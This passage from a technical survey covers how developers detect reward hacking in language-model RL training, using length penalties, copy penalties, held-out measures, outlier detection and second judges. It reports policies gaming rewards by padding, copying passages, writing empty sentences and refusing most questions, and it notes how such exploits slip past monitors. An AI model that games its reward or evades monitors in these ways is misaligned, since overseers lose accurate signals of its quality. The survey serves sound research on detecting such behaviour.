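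The model assumes that the judge's weights stay constant, that the policy can change each feature without affecting the others, and that training finds the best mix. Its most important assumption is the fixed budget. Many developers instead subtract a KL penalty of constant strength, which lets the total distance vary. Then each feature's best value doesn't depend on the others, so cancelling the reward for length takes L to zero and leaves E and Q at 0.41. The exploit continues without growing, but the length monitor reads zero. It is therefore safer to predict that penalizing length will remove the warning than that it will make the exploit grow.

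### Restraining length in PPO

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tested four ways to limit answer length on three datasets. They tripled the KL penalty, added a reward term that fell as answers approached a maximum length, left overlong answers out of the updates, and rescaled the rewards using a running average and standard deviation. In four of the 12 runs, the reward did not rise. These were the runs with the length penalty on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, and the runs that left out overlong answers on Stack Exchange and RLCD.

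Seven of the other eight runs produced shorter answers than ordinary PPO, but all eight produced longer answers than the supervised model. The AI annotators preferred ordinary PPO to all eight, by a statistically significant margin in six cases. The share of the reward gain that came from length stayed roughly the same. In terms of the model, these policies seem to have changed less overall but in much the same direction, so length would still have been a reasonable warning sign.

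Changing the preference data worked better on one dataset. On Stack Exchange, Singhal and colleagues optimized a policy against the reward model trained on length-balanced pairs. Its answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the supervised model and 257 for ordinary PPO, and annotators preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time. Any annotator bias toward longer answers would have worked against this result. But on RLCD the same method won only 44% of comparisons. Removing length helps only if the reward model has learned something else worth optimizing, and on WebGPT the balanced reward model was barely better than guessing. The researchers report no policy result for that dataset.

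On Stack Exchange, better training data for the reward model seems to have helped whether or not answers got shorter, so shorter answers may not have been the reason for the improvement. The researchers also added training pairs in which an answer to the right question beat an answer to a different question, and the resulting policy won 58% of comparisons while writing 256 tokens on average, almost exactly as many as ordinary PPO.

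### Removing length from the reward model

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates length from quality inside the reward model. The model has two outputs that share internal features. Both learn from the preference labels, but training pushes one to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. *ODIN* then discards the length output and trains the policy on the quality output alone.

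Policies trained with ODIN scored higher with AI judges than policies of the same average length trained with an ordinary reward model. This held even though Chen and colleagues used more compute to tune the ordinary runs, which included length penalties and caps on the reward. The length penalty helped, but less than ODIN did. A stronger KL penalty limited the growth in length, but the scores also fell.

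The paper uses response length as an indicator of how much reward hacking has occurred. This is reasonable for an ordinary reward model, but ODIN was built to produce short answers, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of exploitation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) criticizes this family of methods on similar grounds. It accepts that they are effective against length bias but argues that they don't address the wider problem of reward models learning the wrong features. This second paper promotes a rival method, but its objection follows from ODIN's design, which singles out length.

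Newer experiments that restrained length and then measured something else support the more cautious version of the three-feature model. In Weng and colleagues' GLM-4.7-Flash runs, instruction following declined by about the same amount with or without an incentive for shorter answers. But with the incentive, average length fell by a quarter, so a length monitor would have shown an improvement.

Answer length can also change during a penalized run without affecting the final average much. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports that a policy rewarded for shorter answers first wrote longer ones, then shortened them as its performance stabilized. Qwen3-8B's average answer length ended within seven tokens of where it started, so a developer who compared only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the rise.

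Sometimes the extra length is useful. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports that a model's reasoning and answers became much longer during reinforcement learning, which raised suspicion of reward hacking. The researchers added a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens and removed the whole reward at 16,000. Reasoning became much shorter, but accuracy on the CL-bench test fell from 24.6% to 20.9%. The three-feature model excludes this possibility because it assumes that length doesn't affect quality.

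### Penalties that lead to a different exploit

The clearest cases of one exploit replacing another come from retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers questions using passages from a search system. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained such models on word-matching rewards that take little compute and mimic AI judges' criteria. The models learned to copy the passages word for word.

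Nagori tested a format penalty and a separate cleaning step in a two-by-two design, with six matched random seeds. The copy rate was 0.99 with the format penalty and 0.27 with cleaning alone. This is probably because the reward gave credit for overlap between the answer and the passages, so copying was the easiest way left to raise the score once formatting tricks were penalized. A developer who watched only formatting could have concluded that the penalty had worked.

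Copied text often displaced the answer. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, the base model's accuracy was 0.51. Policies from the pipeline's own trainer averaged 0.21, counting only answers they stated themselves. That average covers several policies, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the format penalty. But across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (r = −0.74). When a policy stated its answer before copying, the copied text added clutter but left the answer intact. Another trick, repeating the question inside tags, did not reduce accuracy.

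*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) shows why copying raises the reward. The reward was the share of sentences that a checking model found support for in the passages, and a copied sentence nearly always has support. If the checker accepted 96% of copied sentences and 85% of those the model writes itself, increasing the share of copied sentences from 40% to 70% would raise the reward from 0.894 to 0.927, even though the model's own sentences would be no more reliable.

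They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on this reward with GRPO, then repeated the training with a KL penalty and with a penalty on copying. The table shows results on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. An empty sentence is one the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match measures how often the answers contain the correct facts.

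| Training | Words copied | Average length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The policy trained with the copy penalty copied the least and had the worst exact match. It had learned to decline most questions, which probably accounts for much of the lost accuracy, and many of the sentences it did write were empty. Across the models and question sets that Pham and colleagues tested, the KL and copy penalties led to a shortcut of this kind about nine times out of ten.

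Other simple counts still gave a warning. Under the copy penalty, average length halved and refusals rose more than tenfold. Under the KL penalty, length fell by 18%, just short of the earlier example rule's 20% threshold, but refusals more than doubled.

### Adding penalties as new habits appear

A developer can also keep adding penalties during the run. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on clinical counseling and, separately, on creative writing. The main reward came from models trained on human preferences. Every five steps, another language model read 32 recent answers with their scores and could propose one new penalty for a habit the reward model seemed to favor. A judge subtracted 0.5 from an answer's reward for each active penalty that applied.

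The penalties improved the results on outside benchmarks:

| Training | Counseling, best checkpoint | Counseling, step 200 | Writing, best checkpoint | Writing, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With added penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Penalizing the monitored features produced the favorable outcome described by the three-feature model, where blocking known exploits leaves more of the budget for quality. Scores still fell slightly after their peak, so the penalties may have missed some exploits. Retraining the reward model on the discovered habits didn't prevent reward hacking either.

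In counseling runs without penalties, one of those habits, opening with "Okay", rose from almost none to about 60% of replies. With the method switched on, it rose the same way until a penalty explicitly covered it. A count of shared openings would have been a useful warning during that rise, but once the penalty applied, a low count of "Okay" showed mainly that the penalty was working.

By the end of training, counseling replies from the unpenalized policy matched more than four of the 20 discovered habits on average, while those from the penalized policy matched fewer than two. The penalty targeted those habits directly, so the lower number doesn't show that exploitation declined overall. The benchmark scores are much better evidence because they were never part of the reward.

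### Keeping some measures out of training

A measure is part of training if it affects the reward, the loss or the choice of training data. Length is therefore part of training when developers balance preference data by length or use ODIN, just as it is when they penalize length explicitly. A held-out measure is one that the developer only observes.

When Pham and colleagues tested their own remedy, they separated monitored features that were part of the reward from those that were not. The remedy gives credit only to sentences that the policy writes itself, that say more than the question and that the passages support. Copying is part of this reward, so a low copy share is weak evidence of success. Length and refusals are not part of it, and neither showed a shortcut in any of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The researchers also measured errors with a model from a different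 family than the checker that supplied the reward, and found that the error rate among sentences the policy wrote itself fell by a median of 38%. However, two AI judges rated the complete answers about the same as the base model's.

A held-out measure also has to differ enough from the penalized one to be an independent check. Word count does not qualify if the penalty is on token count, because the two move together. It makes more sense to penalize a specific habit and monitor the broader category. For example, a developer could penalize "Okay" as an opening and track how many answers share the same first three words, whatever they are. If the policy switches to another stock opening, the broader count will rise.

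Repeatedly selecting runs on a held-out measure can gradually turn it into a training signal. If a developer tries ten penalty strengths and keeps the run with the fewest refusals, that run's low refusal count is partly a result of the selection. This pressure is much weaker than it would be if refusals were in the reward, but the developer should still check the chosen run with a measure that wasn't used to choose it.

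A penalized measure can still give a useful warning. If length rises despite a penalty, the judge may be rewarding length by more than the penalty subtracts, and the developer has good reason to investigate. A flat reading, however, becomes hard to interpret. Recording the judge's original score separately from the penalty helps, because the developer can then calculate the correlation between length and the original score.

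## Which further checks make the cheap monitors more useful?

A developer can run a surface monitor at every checkpoint and save costlier checks for the places where they add most. Suppose that 20% of checkpoints involve exploitation, and that the surface alarm has 60% recall and a 15% false alarm rate. Out of 100 checkpoints, the average counts would be:

| | Exploitation | No exploitation | Total |
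|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| No alarm | 8 | 68 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Half of the flagged checkpoints are bad, but so are 8 of the 76 unflagged ones, or about 10.5%. A developer who reviews only the flagged checkpoints will miss these eight and won't know how many they missed.

Human reviewers therefore need to sample unflagged checkpoints too. A random 20 of the 76 would include at least one bad checkpoint about 92% of the time. The sample also gives a rough estimate of the alarm's recall. If reviewers find two bad checkpoints among the 20, there are probably seven or eight among the 76, which puts recall near 60%. Neighboring checkpoints from one run tend to behave similarly, so spreading the sample over the whole run, or over several runs, is better.

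### Choosing what to count before training

One way to miss fewer exploits is to count the right features. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether an audit before training could show which exploit would come first. They trained a small Qwen policy with GRPO on mathematics problems, using judges that compared each answer with a reference answer. They listed 14 kinds of empty response, such as a bare claim to be correct, and measured how often the starting policy produced each kind and how often the judge accepted it. They call the combination exposure:

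exposure = responses per step × share with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and fools the judge half the time is rewarded about 2.6 times per step. A pattern that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.2% of responses is rewarded about 0.5 times per step, so the policy should learn the first pattern sooner.

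Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. Ranking patterns by the judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first pattern in six of those runs, and ranking by the policy's production rate alone predicted it in two. Ranking by exposure was also correct in all six extra runs where the researchers chose two patterns so that one of the simpler rankings would be wrong. The exposure ranking is also consistent with the two CHERRL runs in which the policy never learned a rare feature.

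A developer could adapt the method to open-ended answers by using edited pairs to measure how many undeserved points the judge gives for each feature. For example, suppose emojis appear in 0.5% of answers and add 0.4 undeserved points, while closing compliments appear in 10% and add 0.1. Multiplying frequency by undeserved points gives 0.002 for emojis and 0.01 for compliments, so counting compliments is more urgent. Lyu and colleagues did not test this version because their judges only accepted or rejected answers.

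The researchers also made the patterns much more common than normal by planting them in the fine-tuning data, because the original policy produced them in only 19 of about 175,000 responses. Three control runs without planting showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In some runs, another pattern that the judge accepted more often became dominant later, which is a reason to repeat the audit on later checkpoints.

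All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. When most answers in a GRPO group fail, an empty response that the judge accepts scores far above the group average, so training strongly reinforces it. Developers should therefore plot surface features separately for hard prompts, where a new behavior may appear first.

An audit of listed patterns can't find an exploit that nobody listed, such as a fluent solution with a mistake in it. Wang looked for a more general measure of a judge's weakness. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, judges that were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones before training (a higher AUROC) were fooled less deeply later, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Wang then tested the most promising of eight other predictors on three new judges, and it ordered two of the three pairs correctly. AUROC ordered all three correctly, but a random ranking would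 do so one time in six, so the test was inconclusive.

### Comparing the policy with its own rubric-guided answers

Once training starts, the developer needs to know when real improvement stops. Length could not show this in the rubric experiments, where answers grew in every run. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a measure that uses no outside judge, the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled 10 answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable those answers were under the same policy, with and without the rubric in view:

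gap = average of [ℓ(answer, given the prompt) − ℓ(answer, given the prompt and rubric)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If ℓ is −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 26% less probable without the rubric. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to produce rubric-guided answers without being given the rubric. If the policy learns tricks that only raise the verifier's score, the gap should stop closing.

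This works only if the rubric-guided answers stay good throughout training. In the two runs with the weak verifier, the reference panel's average scores for these answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, always at least 0.32 above the scores for the policy's ordinary answers.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap and the reference reward correlated at 0.91 to 0.97. Two quantities that both rise for most of a run will easily correlate, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in reference reward. In medical runs with the weak verifier, these two points fell on the same step for the policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and 75 steps apart for the one with 32 billion.

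The practical benefit was small in those runs. Stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the best reference reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the peak of the training reward. Longer answers don't seem to explain the gap's behavior, since answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

The gap's main weakness is that it measures quality only as the rubric defines it. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end, although judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the original model's answers. A developer who relied on the gap would have kept training. Computing the gap also takes 3,000 answers per checkpoint, six times as many as a surface monitor with 500 prompts, although no one has to grade them.

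### Measuring how unusual the answers have become

Outlier detection can respond to changes that no one thought to count. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* trains a special reward model that converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, before scoring it. Training keeps the information that helps predict people's preferences and penalizes the rest. The monitor then compares the policy's vectors with those of the supervised model in four steps:

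1. Calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the vectors for the supervised model's answers.
2. For each new answer with vector s, calculate d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ), the squared Mahalanobis distance.
3. Flag the answer if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time among the supervised model's answers, assuming their vectors follow a normal distribution.
4. Report the share of answers flagged.

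This distance accounts for how features normally vary together. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An answer 1.5 above average on both has a d² of about 2.4, well below the 1% cutoff of 9.2. An answer 1.5 above average on one and 1.5 below on the other has a d² of 45, even though neither value is unusual by itself.

The researchers tested the indicator on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When these models trained with an ordinary reward model, the flagged share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Answers that GPT-4 labeled as reward hacking had much larger distances than other answers. Outliers in the ordinary reward model's internal representation did not reliably correspond to hacking. A developer would therefore need to train the special model, though the policy can get its reward from a different model.

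The results show less clearly how many extra exploits the indicator would catch. GPT-4 was told to look for excessive caution, off-target answers, and verbose or repetitive text, and counts of length and hedging already cover much of that. The main results are plots, which show a clear separation but don't give the false alarm rate at a particular threshold. An answer can also be unusual because it is better. And the indicator is no longer a held-out measure if the developer also penalizes the distance during training, as the paper does.

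In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a detector on exploits instead of looking for outliers. One policy searches for weaknesses in a fixed reward model, while the detector, called an "auditor", learns to recognize answers that exploit them from the reward model's internal representations. The auditor then lowers the reward for suspicious answers in the main training run. This reduced sycophancy, length bias and cheating on code, but because the auditor affects the training reward, it isn't a held-out measure either.

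### Grading with a second judge

The self-internalization gap and the outlier share measure quality only indirectly. A developer can estimate it more directly by having a stronger judge grade some answers and keeping its scores out of training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this every 20 steps. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the gold judge. Both graded answers to prompts that the policy had not trained on.

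For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical questions, the gold score and the training judge's score rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Ignoring a random half of the criteria at each step reduced that fall to 16.4 points.

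A surface monitor would probably have flagged the science run, because the late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all of them hit the length limit. The second judge could then have confirmed that the drift was harmful and shown when the decline began.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger judge, cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-4o-mini grades 1,000 answers at every step, having Claude Sonnet 4.6 also grade 1,000 answers every 20 steps would roughly double the judging bill. Having it grade 300 instead would add about 30%.

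Yang and colleagues interpret the divergence in the curves rather than the size of the gap. A gold judge that always scores 10 points too low can't make the gold curve fall while the other rises, but errors that change with the policy can. If the gold judge lowers its scores for headers and the policy adds more of them, the gold score may fall even though the content is as good as before.

Shared errors cause the opposite problem. Let Q be true quality, S the error that both judges make, and P and G the errors specific to the proxy judge and the gold judge:

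proxy score − gold score = (Q + S + P) − (Q + S + G) = P − G

S cancels out of the gap between the scores, so the gap doesn't measure it. If both judges increasingly overrate confident false claims, S rises. As long as S rises faster than Q falls, both scores go up and the run looks healthy.

Some evidence suggests that exploits carry over between judges. Wang showed a Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge, but those that had fooled the two stronger ones partly did. The invented-rule trick in the study of reasoning judges also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training.

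A panel of strong models doesn't fully solve this problem. In the rubric experiments, each member of the reference panel agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, but the members' F1 against the labels of medical and science experts (averaged over passes and fails) was only about 0.80. The difference isn't an estimate of shared error, because the two figures come from different measures and different answers, and experts also disagree with each other. However, the strong training verifier matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so when the panel rejected a criterion that this verifier had credited, the panel may sometimes have been wrong.

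A second judge from a different model family should share fewer errors with the first. It also makes sense for people to grade some answers that both judges rate highly, for the same reason that they should review unflagged checkpoints.

### Putting the checks together

How a developer combines two checks affects the result as much as which checks they are. Take the 100 checkpoints from the start of the section, and suppose a second check has 80% recall, a 10% false alarm rate, and errors unrelated to those of the surface alarm. The average results would be:

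| Rule for sending a checkpoint to human review | Checkpoints sent | Exploited ones found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface alarm alone | 24 | 12 of 20 | 50% | 60% |
| Both checks raise an alarm | 10.8 | 9.6 of 20 | 89% | 48% |
| Either check raises an alarm | 37.2 | 18.4 of 20 | 49% | 92% |

Using the second check only to confirm alarms from the first saves reviewers' time and requires running it on only 24 checkpoints, but misses more than half of the exploitation. Reviewing every checkpoint where either check raises an alarm finds nearly all of it, but requires running the second check on every checkpoint and reviewing about 50% more checkpoints.

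Real checks won't be fully independent. A fluent false claim can leave length unchanged and also be missed by a second judge, so the true recall of the "either" rule would probably be below 92%. A surface monitor is therefore best paired with a check that detects different exploits, even if another check performs better alone.

The table lists the main options, including the evaluator stress test and the log-reading agent. The costs come from experiments described in this and earlier sections, and would differ in other runs.

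| Check | Cost | Outside labels | Exploits it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface counts | About 500 answers per reading | None | Padding, heavy formatting, known stock phrases |
| Log-reading agent | About 5 cents per finished run | None | Repeated habits, including ones nobody listed |
| Audit before training | A few thousand answers, plus judge calls | Examples known to be bad | Listed patterns that the policy already produces |
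| Evaluator stress test | Ten edits per answer, each rescored | Some, to set the threshold | Mainly formatting exploits |
| Self-internalization gap | About 3,000 answers per checkpoint | None, but it needs a rubric | Tricks that satisfy the verifier without meeting the rubric |
| Outlier share | Training a special reward model | Preference labels | Answers unlike the supervised model's |
| Second judge | About 20 times the training judge's price per answer | None | Errors that the two judges don't share |
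| Human comparison | About $1,200 per checkpoint for 400 pairs | People supply them | Whatever the reviewers have the time and expertise to notice |
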